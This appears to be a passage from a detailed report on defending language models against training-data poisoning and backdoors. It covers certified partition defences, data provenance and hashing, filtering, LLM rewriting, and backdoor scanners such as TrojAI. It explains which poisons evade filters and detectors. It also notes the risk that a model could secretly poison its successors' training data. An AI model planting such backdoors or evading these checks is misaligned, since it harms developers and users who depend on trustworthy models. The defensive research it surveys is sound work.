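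Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models told triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The backdoored models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

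The same result held for three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%. Researchers had designed these triggers to evade particular detectors, but reconstructing the triggers was no harder than installing them.

The theorem assumes that the defender has white-box access and a representative set of labelled triggers. A defender who already has hundreds of poisoned documents has overcome much of the difficulty. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not by itself supply those examples, and that an attacker can make them scarce. A developer might collect some after an incident, or generate candidates with a trigger-search tool, which worked in Kaneko's tests until the triggers became complicated. Reconstructing the rule is also a separate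 task from removing the behaviour.

The proof does not cover several kinds of attack. A trainer can tamper with the random numbers, as in the loan example, or write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An attacker can also optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key, so that the inputs carry information the labels do not, or have the model consult an outside service that holds the key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has used one of those routes to gain cryptographic protection. The result is useful to a developer that trains its own model on other people's text, but of little use to someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

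### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender with no examples of the trigger may still be able to remove its effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping around at some large number like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets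 wrong.

Similarly, a backdoored model must be accurate on most inputs, or nobody would use it. Suppose the true answer is a nearly linear function of the input, as a property's price might be of its size and age. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on them and uses the outputs to calculate a linear estimate for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. This works because the attacker can corrupt the model's answer at the suspicious input, but cannot corrupt its answers at most random points without ruining its accuracy. The method requires no access to the weights and no new training data.

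Goldwasser and colleagues prove the guarantee only under narrow conditions. The true answers must be close to linear functions, to polynomials or to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees, and the inputs must follow a known, even distribution. The method also amplifies errors. In its basic linear version, the model has to be about 20n times more accurate than the final prediction, where n is the number of input features. For polynomials, the loss of accuracy increases steeply with the degree. Nobody has shown that the right answer to a question in English has a structure of this kind, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

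### Training methods that come with a proof

Certified defences limit how much any sample can influence the outcome, without having to find the poison. The best-known method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice and decides every prediction by a vote among the models.

A fixed formula assigns each sample to a slice. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the total. The assignment must depend only on the sample, because otherwise an attacker could add a few images and move all the others into different slices. With this rule, a poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on its slice. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

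Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an image, with 620 for the winning answer, 300 for the runner-up and 80 for other answers. Each vote that the attacker moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned samples that cannot change the result is therefore:

(620 − 300) / 2 = 160

Moving exactly 160 votes ties the two answers at 460, so the guarantee covers either 160 or 159 added or removed samples, depending on which answer the tie-breaking rule favours. Altering a sample counts as removing one and adding another, and may affect two slices, so the guarantee covers only about 80 altered samples. The method does not need clean data to begin with, because if the dataset already contains up to 160 planted samples, deleting them would not have changed the answer.

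The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and traffic signs. The last column below gives the number of added or removed samples at which the ensemble was still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Training data | Slices | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
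|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More slices allow a larger guarantee in principle, since the maximum is half the number of models. But with the photographs, going from 50 slices to 250 made both accuracy and the typical guarantee worse, because weaker models disagree more and the winning answer leads by fewer votes. Even the best setting guaranteed half of the images against only nine changes in 50,000.

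The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each can use its own slice only to learn the labels. With 1,000 slices of the photographs, this version was 89% accurate and withstood 392 false labels. An organisation that collects its own images and pays outsiders to label them could benefit, provided it actually controls the images.

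A certified answer can still be wrong. If most of the models make the same mistake without being poisoned, the guarantee applies to that mistake too.

### Extending the proofs to language models

Generated text is harder to certify than a choice among ten labels. Each token depends on those before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows, and the number of possible replies is enormous. Research from 2025 certified text classifiers against backdoors, and other work from that year covered learning from a continuous stream of data, including human feedback. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides the first such guarantees for generated text.

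A defense against poisoning can guarantee stability or validity. Stability means that poisoning cannot change any token of a reply, while validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful reply. Validity is often what matters, since many differences in wording are harmless. Suppose that 500 models vote on the next word, with 200 votes each for two harmless words and 100 for a dangerous one. Because the harmless words are tied, a single poisoned sample could decide between them, so stability is not guaranteed. But to make the dangerous word win, the attacker would have to take about 67 votes, drawn from both harmless words.

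In the main experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools in response to a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different valid tool. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. The experiment does not show how much the slicing reduced accuracy, because it did not include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples.

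Running the system is the larger burden. On one graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because all 500 copies had to run in turn. Running them at the same time would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for longer text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also used 20 slices of preference data, in which people indicate which of two replies is better. If an attacker changed one example, the basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a reply. With nine changed examples, it could guarantee less than one token on average. Ruling out a specific harmful continuation was easier. With nine changed examples, the system could do this for an average of more than 20 tokens, if the attacker had to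 succeed on a whole batch of prompts at once.

Voting may help more in practice than the proofs guarantee. In a test where an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest attack success rate for a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. However, the test used an existing attack that nobody had redesigned to defeat voting.

None of these guarantees covers pretraining. All 500 copies start from the same base model, so if that model already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer. The certificate would then show a large margin. Ghitu and Wicker limit their claims to later training and list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

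Applying the partition method to pretraining looks impractical. Withstanding 250 planted documents would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text into 500 slices would leave each model 520 million tokens, enough for about 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A model that small could not do the work people expect of a modern chatbot. The survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) still describes preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines as an open challenge.

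A certified defence is a realistic option for a classifier, or for a narrow fine-tuning task where a wrong action would be expensive. A buyer should ask which stage of training the certificate covers, how many changed samples it allows and how accurate the system is with the defence switched on. The buyer should then compare the number of changed samples allowed with the number an attacker could plausibly supply, since a guarantee against nine changes offers little protection if one contractor provides a thousand examples.

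### Whether it helps that the attacker moves first

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage even without a proof. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the finished model. The company had an interest in this conclusion, since it used the argument to justify publishing the 250-document result, but the point about timing is sound, if limited.

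When attackers target a model's inputs, the developer has already released the model with its defence, and they can study both for as long as they like. The 13 published defences that one team broke were meant to stop this kind of attack. A poisoner acts first and has to guess what the defender will do. Planted text in a stored dataset stays the same while detection methods improve, and the developer can search the dataset again with a tool that did not exist when the attacker wrote the text. The poison also has to survive later stages of training that the attacker may know little about.

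Attackers must plant text before developers filter it, but this is less of a handicap when they can predict the filters. The software that prepares some open datasets is public, so an attacker can test poisoned text on it and rewrite whatever the filters remove. Attackers can't do this with commercial developers that keep their filters private. Certified defences do not depend on secrecy, because their proofs hold even against an attacker who knows the data, the model's design and the training procedure.

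The argument also assumes that the attacker commits only once. Developers collect web data repeatedly, and someone whose first attempt fails can post a new version before the next collection. If a system keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft's Tay did, an attacker can see the results of each attempt within hours. Retrieval requires hardly any commitment, because the owner of a web page can change it after the system is deployed.

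When the company that trained the model is the attacker, the defender can respond after the attack but may gain no advantage from doing so. Someone who can only query the model cannot detect the signature backdoor, however much time they have.

Anthropic's argument applies best to a developer that trains on a fixed archive, records where each document came from and keeps checking after the model is deployed. Even that developer must find the poison before the attacker uses the trigger, which could happen whenever the attacker chooses. If the developer has released the weights, finding the backdoor later will not repair copies already downloaded.

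## Filtering and rewriting training data

The usual steps for keeping poison out of training data are to record where the data came from, protect it against later changes, remove duplicates, filter out suspicious items and rewrite what remains. The first two steps can show that nobody has altered a file since a certain date. The later steps require judging whether the file's content is harmful, which is much harder.

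The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (May 2025) gives official guidance on most of these steps. The agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Recording where data came from

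A provenance record lists each item's source and every later change. The NSA guidance recommends keeping the record in a ledger that people can add to but not edit, with a cryptographic signature from whoever makes each revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

A record of where training data came from and which models used it can narrow the search once someone has found poisoned data, though it does not detect the poison itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. A developer with good records could find everything else it had collected from those repositories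 and every model it had trained on that data.

Filtering data by source mostly takes labour and storage. This is manageable for fine-tuning data, which comes from few suppliers. For web data, a page's address is weak evidence of who wrote the text on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests flagging pages where anyone can post without an account, or giving them less weight. In its survey of about 373,000 pages with comments, up to 23% allowed such posting. It also suggests comparing successive captures of a page and treating newly added user text as riskier. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning by this route, but the model would lose a great deal of genuine discussion.

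A failure becomes apparent when investigators cannot trace an item, but a developer can test for it in advance by trying to trace a random sample. Certificates from suppliers are weaker evidence. The guidance advises buyers to ask for formal certification that datasets and models contain no *known* compromised data, which does not cover undiscovered poison.

### Fixing data against later change

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If a dataset consists of web addresses, its maintainer can publish a hash of the file at each address, and anyone who downloads the dataset can discard files that no longer match their hashes. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images, provided the maintainer computed the hashes before the replacement.

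The check also discards a lot of harmless data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with a new download from 2023. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Most of the changes were probably innocent, because websites often resize or compress their images. The paper's search for altered images on domains that had changed hands, in this dataset and in the much larger LAION-400M, found no sign of an attack. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

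Before that study, only two of the datasets it examined included hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. The maintainers of six larger datasets added hashes after the team contacted them. The team also added a hash check to the download tool that made about 75% of the requests the team had recorded, but the check protects only people who turn it on.

Wikipedia needs a different fix because its articles are supposed to change. One proposal is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't time an edit to land just before an article is copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so random ordering would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles. The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors reverse about half of malicious edits within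 five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Attackers could still repeat their edits, or choose articles that get little attention and languages with few moderators. Of the 35 non-English editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Hashes and signatures cannot detect poison added before the data was hashed or signed. If a planted comment is already on a page when the crawler arrives, it gets a valid hash. The NSA guidance acknowledges that web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, and advises organisations that cannot vet such data themselves not to use it for now.

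### Removing duplicates

Developers find exact copies by comparing hashes and near-copies by measuring how much text two documents share. The guidance recommends removing these duplicates to stop a model from overfitting to repeated passages, and does not present this as a defence against poisoning. Deduplication should still catch a careless attacker who posts the same page many times.

In the study of planted comments, removing duplicate documents did not change how many poisoned pages survived, probably because each comment was a small part of a different page. Comparing paragraphs instead would catch a comment posted word for word on many sites, but it would also delete quotations and legal notices that legitimately recur. An attacker can also use a language model to produce thousands of differently worded versions of a comment at little cost.

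Deduplication can interfere with another defence. For web-crawled data, the guidance recommends trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. Deduplication removes the copies this check relies on, so developers have to count them first. A propaganda network can also pass the check by publishing the same item on many websites.

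### How the main filters work

Ordinary quality filters are designed to remove junk, so they catch poison only when it looks like junk. In the comment study, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The comments that passed included the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. Testing text against a public filter may therefore help an attacker less than expected.

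Filters aimed at poison look for other signs. The simplest is a word-frequency check, which compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one:

ratio for a word = count in the suspect data / count in the trusted data

The filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in the trusted data, and removes samples containing words with unusually high ratios. For example, a trigger word that occurs 400 times in the suspect data and never in the trusted data has a ratio of 400, counting the zero as one. This takes little compute, but it also flags new product names and unfamiliar formatting, and it misses poisoned samples written in ordinary words.

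A developer can instead use a language model to judge each item. The model can flag a harmful instruction or a suspicious theme even when every word is common. This takes much more compute, because the model has to process the whole dataset, and its decisions depend on what the developer tells it to look for.

Other filters examine a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. Suppose an attacker has added spam containing a trigger phrase to a training set and labelled it "not spam". A classifier trained on this data labels both legitimate mail and the triggered spam "not spam", but it relies on the trigger phrase only for the spam, so the representations may differ. Activation clustering sorts the representations of all items with the same label into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect.

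Spectral signatures, a related method, finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the items that lie furthest along it. If hᵢ is the representation of item i, h̄ is the average and v is that direction, the item's score is:

scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Both methods work only if the poisoned items share something that distinguishes them from the clean data. In their original form, they also require the developer to train a model on the suspect data before cleaning it. They are harder to apply to language models, whose training data usually has no small set of labels to sort by.

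Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first tried the two simpler filters on a standard poison with a fixed trigger word, and both removed every poisoned sample. The word-frequency check flagged nothing else, while the judge also flagged 6% of the other samples, which were objectionable for different reasons. The researchers then tuned both filters to another known poison, but the word-frequency check caught none of it, while the judge caught all of it. Using both kinds of filter is therefore worthwhile.

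### Filtering a billion documents

If a dataset contains only a little poison, the NSA guidance suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber it rather than searching for it. In the 250-document experiments, published later the same year, extra clean text gave no protection against backdoors. Developers therefore have to find the poisoned documents, which may be extremely rare.

Take a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches all 250 and has a false positive rate of 1%. The number of clean documents it flags is:

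1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Reviewers would need more than 80 working years to spend a minute on each flagged document. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4 million.

A developer could delete everything the filter flags. That would remove only 1% of the data, whereas the open pipeline in the comment study discarded more than 90% of the pages it processed. But the developer would not learn whether anyone had poisoned the data. Deletion could also make the model more biased, because a filter that looks for unusual wording is likely to remove more text in dialects and specialist language.

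Missed poison is a more serious problem than deleted clean text. If a filter catches a share d of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them to get through has to plant:

n / (1 − d)

An attacker who needs to get 250 documents past a filter must plant 266 if the filter catches 6% of them, 2,500 if it catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A good filter makes an attack harder but not impossible. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for the attacker to plant the extra documents.

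Checking by hand would be unlikely to reveal that a filter had failed, because someone who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A better test is to add known poison to a copy of the dataset, run the filter and count how much gets through, although the result applies only to the kinds of poison tested.

Checking flagged examples by hand is much more feasible for fine-tuning data. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the same filter flags those 250 and about 500 clean ones. One person could read all 750 or so in a day or two, but might not recognise the poisoned ones.

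### Poison that filters miss

Draganov and colleagues also tested their filters on a subtler kind of poison, which gives a model a favourable attitude to a chosen subject. Every version of the word-frequency check and the judge caught less than 6% of it, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The filters flagged clean data at similar or higher rates, 3.6% for the word-frequency check and 7.8% for the judge. When the judge had not been told about the attack, it flagged at most 1.2% of the poison, a smaller share than it flagged of clean data. Deleting what it flagged from a mixed dataset would therefore slightly increase the share that is poisoned.

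Examining representations did not help much either. The attack success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini was 30% to 64% after activation clustering, depending on the subject, and 36% to 78% after spectral signatures. Discarding a tenth of the data at random also gave 36% to 78%. The researchers took the representations from a separate, general-purpose text model, so the result is weaker evidence about versions that examine the model being trained. They also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which an ordinary defender would not have, and it stopped only one attack out of four.

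Some features of the test favoured the attacker. In the main experiments the whole training set was poisoned, which is more than most outsiders could arrange. The attack's strength depended on the share of data that was poisoned, which was not true of the backdoors in the 250-document experiments, so limiting how much any one supplier contributes should reduce the risk. The team did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything. It recommends adding checks on the finished model.

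Another team had similar results with a different attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations caught none of the poison. The poisoned examples were fluent, on topic and not overtly harmful. The NSA guidance recommends anomaly detection on the grounds that poison is statistically unusual, but these examples were not unusual in any way the detectors could measure.

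*TraceGuard* (2026) describes "an arms race" in which attackers adapt their poison to each new detection rule. Its proposed filter, for datasets of captioned images, looks for the influence that poisoned examples must have on the model for the attack to succeed, which attackers cannot remove. It ranks the examples by several features associated with that influence and removes those near the top of every ranking. The defender still has to decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many are poisoned, so the filter may leave enough poison for the attack to work or discard good data.

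### Rewriting what remains

A language model can rewrite every training item in the hope that the harmful part does not survive, which avoids the need to decide which items are poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on four small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It used five published backdoor attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. Each attack had a training set of 800 samples, half of them poisoned.

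In their method, a program finds the three most similar items in a collection of harmless prompts and shows them to the rewriting model as examples. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to assume that an attacker had altered the text and to remove any malicious intent. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten data and counted a triggered request as a successful attack if the model did not refuse it.

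The comparison included three other kinds of defence. In plain paraphrasing, the rewriter only rewords the text. CROW changes the training procedure to make the model's internal layers behave more consistently. The remaining two methods change how the poisoned model produces answers without changing the model itself. The decoding defence tries different settings for how randomly the model chooses words, and CleanGen replaces words that seem to come from a backdoor. The success rates below are averages over all the attacks and models. The times are for one attack on the largest model, from rewriting to the final test.

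| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| Decoding | 67.1% | 6.1 minutes |

Rewriting with examples worked best on average and added 38.5% to the running time. CleanGen was slightly better on one model, the larger Qwen, where it reduced the success rate to 14.7%, compared with 16.5% for rewriting. But CleanGen made answering about 100 times slower, and that delay would affect every answer for as long as the system ran, whereas a developer would rewrite the training data only once.

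The improvement is large, but almost a third of the triggered requests still succeeded. On the larger Llama model, 44.6% did. Some of this compliance may be unrelated to the backdoor, since in a separate test the two Qwen models complied with 20% and 27% of harmful requests before any poisoning.

That separate test used poison without a trigger, which made up 2% of 5,000 samples. Without a defence, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced this to 26% to 35%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 57% to 73%. The harmless examples therefore matter most when the poison has no odd trigger phrase that paraphrasing could disrupt.

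Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof does not quantify the increase, so unlike a certified defence, it puts no limit on the attack success rate. The rewritten text seems to have remained useful. On an ordinary instruction dataset, models fine-tuned on text rewritten with examples scored at least as well, on average over seven benchmarks, as models fine-tuned on the original.

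The study tested five existing attacks, none of them adapted to survive rewriting, and several used conspicuous triggers such as "Current year: 2024". Other experiments suggest that rewriting removes poison that depends on exact wording but leaves much of the poison that depends on meaning. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned web pages in the comment study, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but false comparisons between companies or products survived in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's claims, and the model had no basis for identifying these as false.

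Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every response in their poisoned datasets. In seven of eight tests, the attack then succeeded less often than when a random tenth of the data was discarded instead. But the success rate after paraphrasing was still above 20% in seven of the eight tests.

A large developer could afford to rewrite its training data. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter processed 800 short samples in 1.13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a billion samples would take one processor about 2.7 years, or a thousand processors about a day. Web documents are longer, so rewriting them would take several times as long. The developer should keep the signed originals, because the rewriter may introduce errors, and should vet the rewriting model as carefully as it would vet any supplier.

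A developer can check rewritten data by searching it for strings and claims known to have been in the original. As with filters, this check only covers poison the developer already knows about.

### What AI developers disclose about screening

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well commercial developers carry out these steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of major AI companies, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies were least open about. EU rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Such a summary would help outsiders judge where poisoned data could enter, but not whether the screening works.

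Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's risk report also considers whether one of its models might poison the training data of later ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, lists this among eight ways the company thinks misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Records of outside suppliers would not be enough against such an attack, because the poison would come from inside the company.

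The number of people who supply feedback can also be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. The lapse it describes concerned weapons information, and the article doesn't suggest that anyone poisoned the data. But a developer that relies on vendors to vet contributors needs to know how well the vendors do it.

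Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities privately with one another, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* names data poisoning as an example. Customers do not benefit directly from this. The NSA guidance describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method. It says model providers should ideally disclose their filtering methods, with evidence such as test results, and customers should review those claims before accepting a model. A useful disclosure would state which kinds of poison the provider planted in its own data as a test, how much of each got through the filters, and how much clean data the filters removed.

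## Scanning a finished model for backdoors and removing them

Many organisations buy or download a finished model without ever seeing its training data, and have to judge it from the files they receive. Scanners look for signs of a backdoor in such a model, and repair methods try to remove one. Nearly all of these tools need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, so they cannot help a customer who can only send questions to a company's online service. Proofs also show that a model's trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical scanner would find. The tests described here cover backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary means.

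The largest series of tests came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It covered only detection at first and added removal in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. The US standards agency NIST trained sets of clean and poisoned models in successive rounds, usually with one type of task per round. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models it had kept hidden from the teams.

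The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every poisoned model above every clean one scores 1.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes some of a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for those changes without running the model. One TrojAI team calculated statistics for each layer of many models that it knew to be clean or poisoned. These included the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from poisoned ones. To scan a new model, it calculated the same statistics and gave them to the classifier.

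A simpler version examines only the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each category. If a backdoor makes the model put any image with the trigger into the attacker's category, that category covers a much wider range of images than the others, and large positive weights tend to build up in its row. The scanner adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier.

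Weight analysis is fast. Reese and colleagues report results for the statistical method in seven rounds, and in six of them it scanned all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. Weight analysis also avoids the risk of running a suspect program.

However, its accuracy fell as models grew, even when the training data and trigger type stayed the same. A small network needs most of its weights for its normal task, so a backdoor has to change a few of them by a large amount, whereas a large network has enough spare capacity for a backdoor to consist of many tiny changes that each look like normal variation. Reese and colleagues add that larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

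### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the input that causes it. For an image classifier, the scanner picks a category and places a random patch on a set of clean images. It calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of the chosen category, adjusts the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats until the classifier assigns nearly all the images to that category. A penalty on size keeps the patch small. The scanner then does the same for the other categories. Most need a large patch, so a category that needs only a tiny one is suspicious.

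Searching every category is slow. A method called K-Arm spends more time on categories where the patch is already small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

Text is harder to search than images because a scanner can't adjust a word gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of categories to try, so whoever runs the scan may not know which behaviour to look for.

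One TrojAI team searched for backdoors by looking for memorised text. A backdoored model has usually learned to pair a rare trigger with a particular response, so the trigger predicts the response unusually well. The team had the model generate text and scored how much more likely each continuation was after its own opening than in general. A very high score suggested that the model had memorised the pair.

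The table gives the AUC in TrojAI's rounds. The second column covers the statistical method, and the third covers trigger inversion and related methods that examine how a model reacts to inputs. A range covers results from several rounds or teams.

| Task | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | – | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
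| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Two teams got a perfect score in the language-model round of April 2024, which tested one collection of models that NIST had poisoned. That result is compatible with the warning from Reese and colleagues that large language models are an unsolved security challenge, for which traditional detection methods are obsolete and require too much computation, because they are mainly concerned with triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

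A perfect AUC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. An operator with a single suspect model has no other models to rank it against, so they need a threshold that works on its own. The teams reported cross-entropy as well, which penalises a detector for giving the correct verdict a low probability. The better of the two scored 0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 76% for the correct verdict (e^−0.28), even though it ranked the models perfectly.

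### Detectors that work in one round and fail in the next

Hidden test models matter because a detector can overfit, learning accidental features of its training examples. With many statistics and few example models, some statistics will separate clean from poisoned models by coincidence. The statistical method scored 0.99 in the first two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third. The rounds differed in other ways, so overfitting may be only part of the explanation. Still, a buyer who had seen only the first two results would have expected too much.

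Moving a technique to a new type of AI was harder still. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language and took teams a lot of work to adapt. In at least one exception, a detector for agents in a simple game kept an AUC of 0.98 in new game environments with no adjustment.

Many of these detectors also need a supply of known poisoned models. For one image scanner, accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models used to train it. NIST could train hundreds of small classifiers for this purpose. Training hundreds of large language models would cost far more, and attackers do not publish their poisoned models.

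### Clean models that look poisoned

A model can develop backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted. If the cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass rather than the cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Trigger inversion tends to find them because it searches for any small change to the input that reliably changes the model's answer.

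One team found that natural trojans caused many false alarms, particularly in models that had not been trained on deliberately misleading inputs, a technique called adversarial training. To reduce these alarms, the team compared each candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between the two categories. If a patch makes the model mistake a dog for a cow only by adding features that real cows have, the weakness is probably natural rather than planted.

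An attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it like a planted one, so these alarms give the operator a reason to repair the model. But they are not evidence that the supplier or anyone else tampered with it.

Backdoors are also hard to find in language models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, inputs that get a model past its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

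### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The best-documented scanner for language models takes advantage of memorisation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from, trigger included. Their scanner does not need to know the trigger or train any model. It has four steps:

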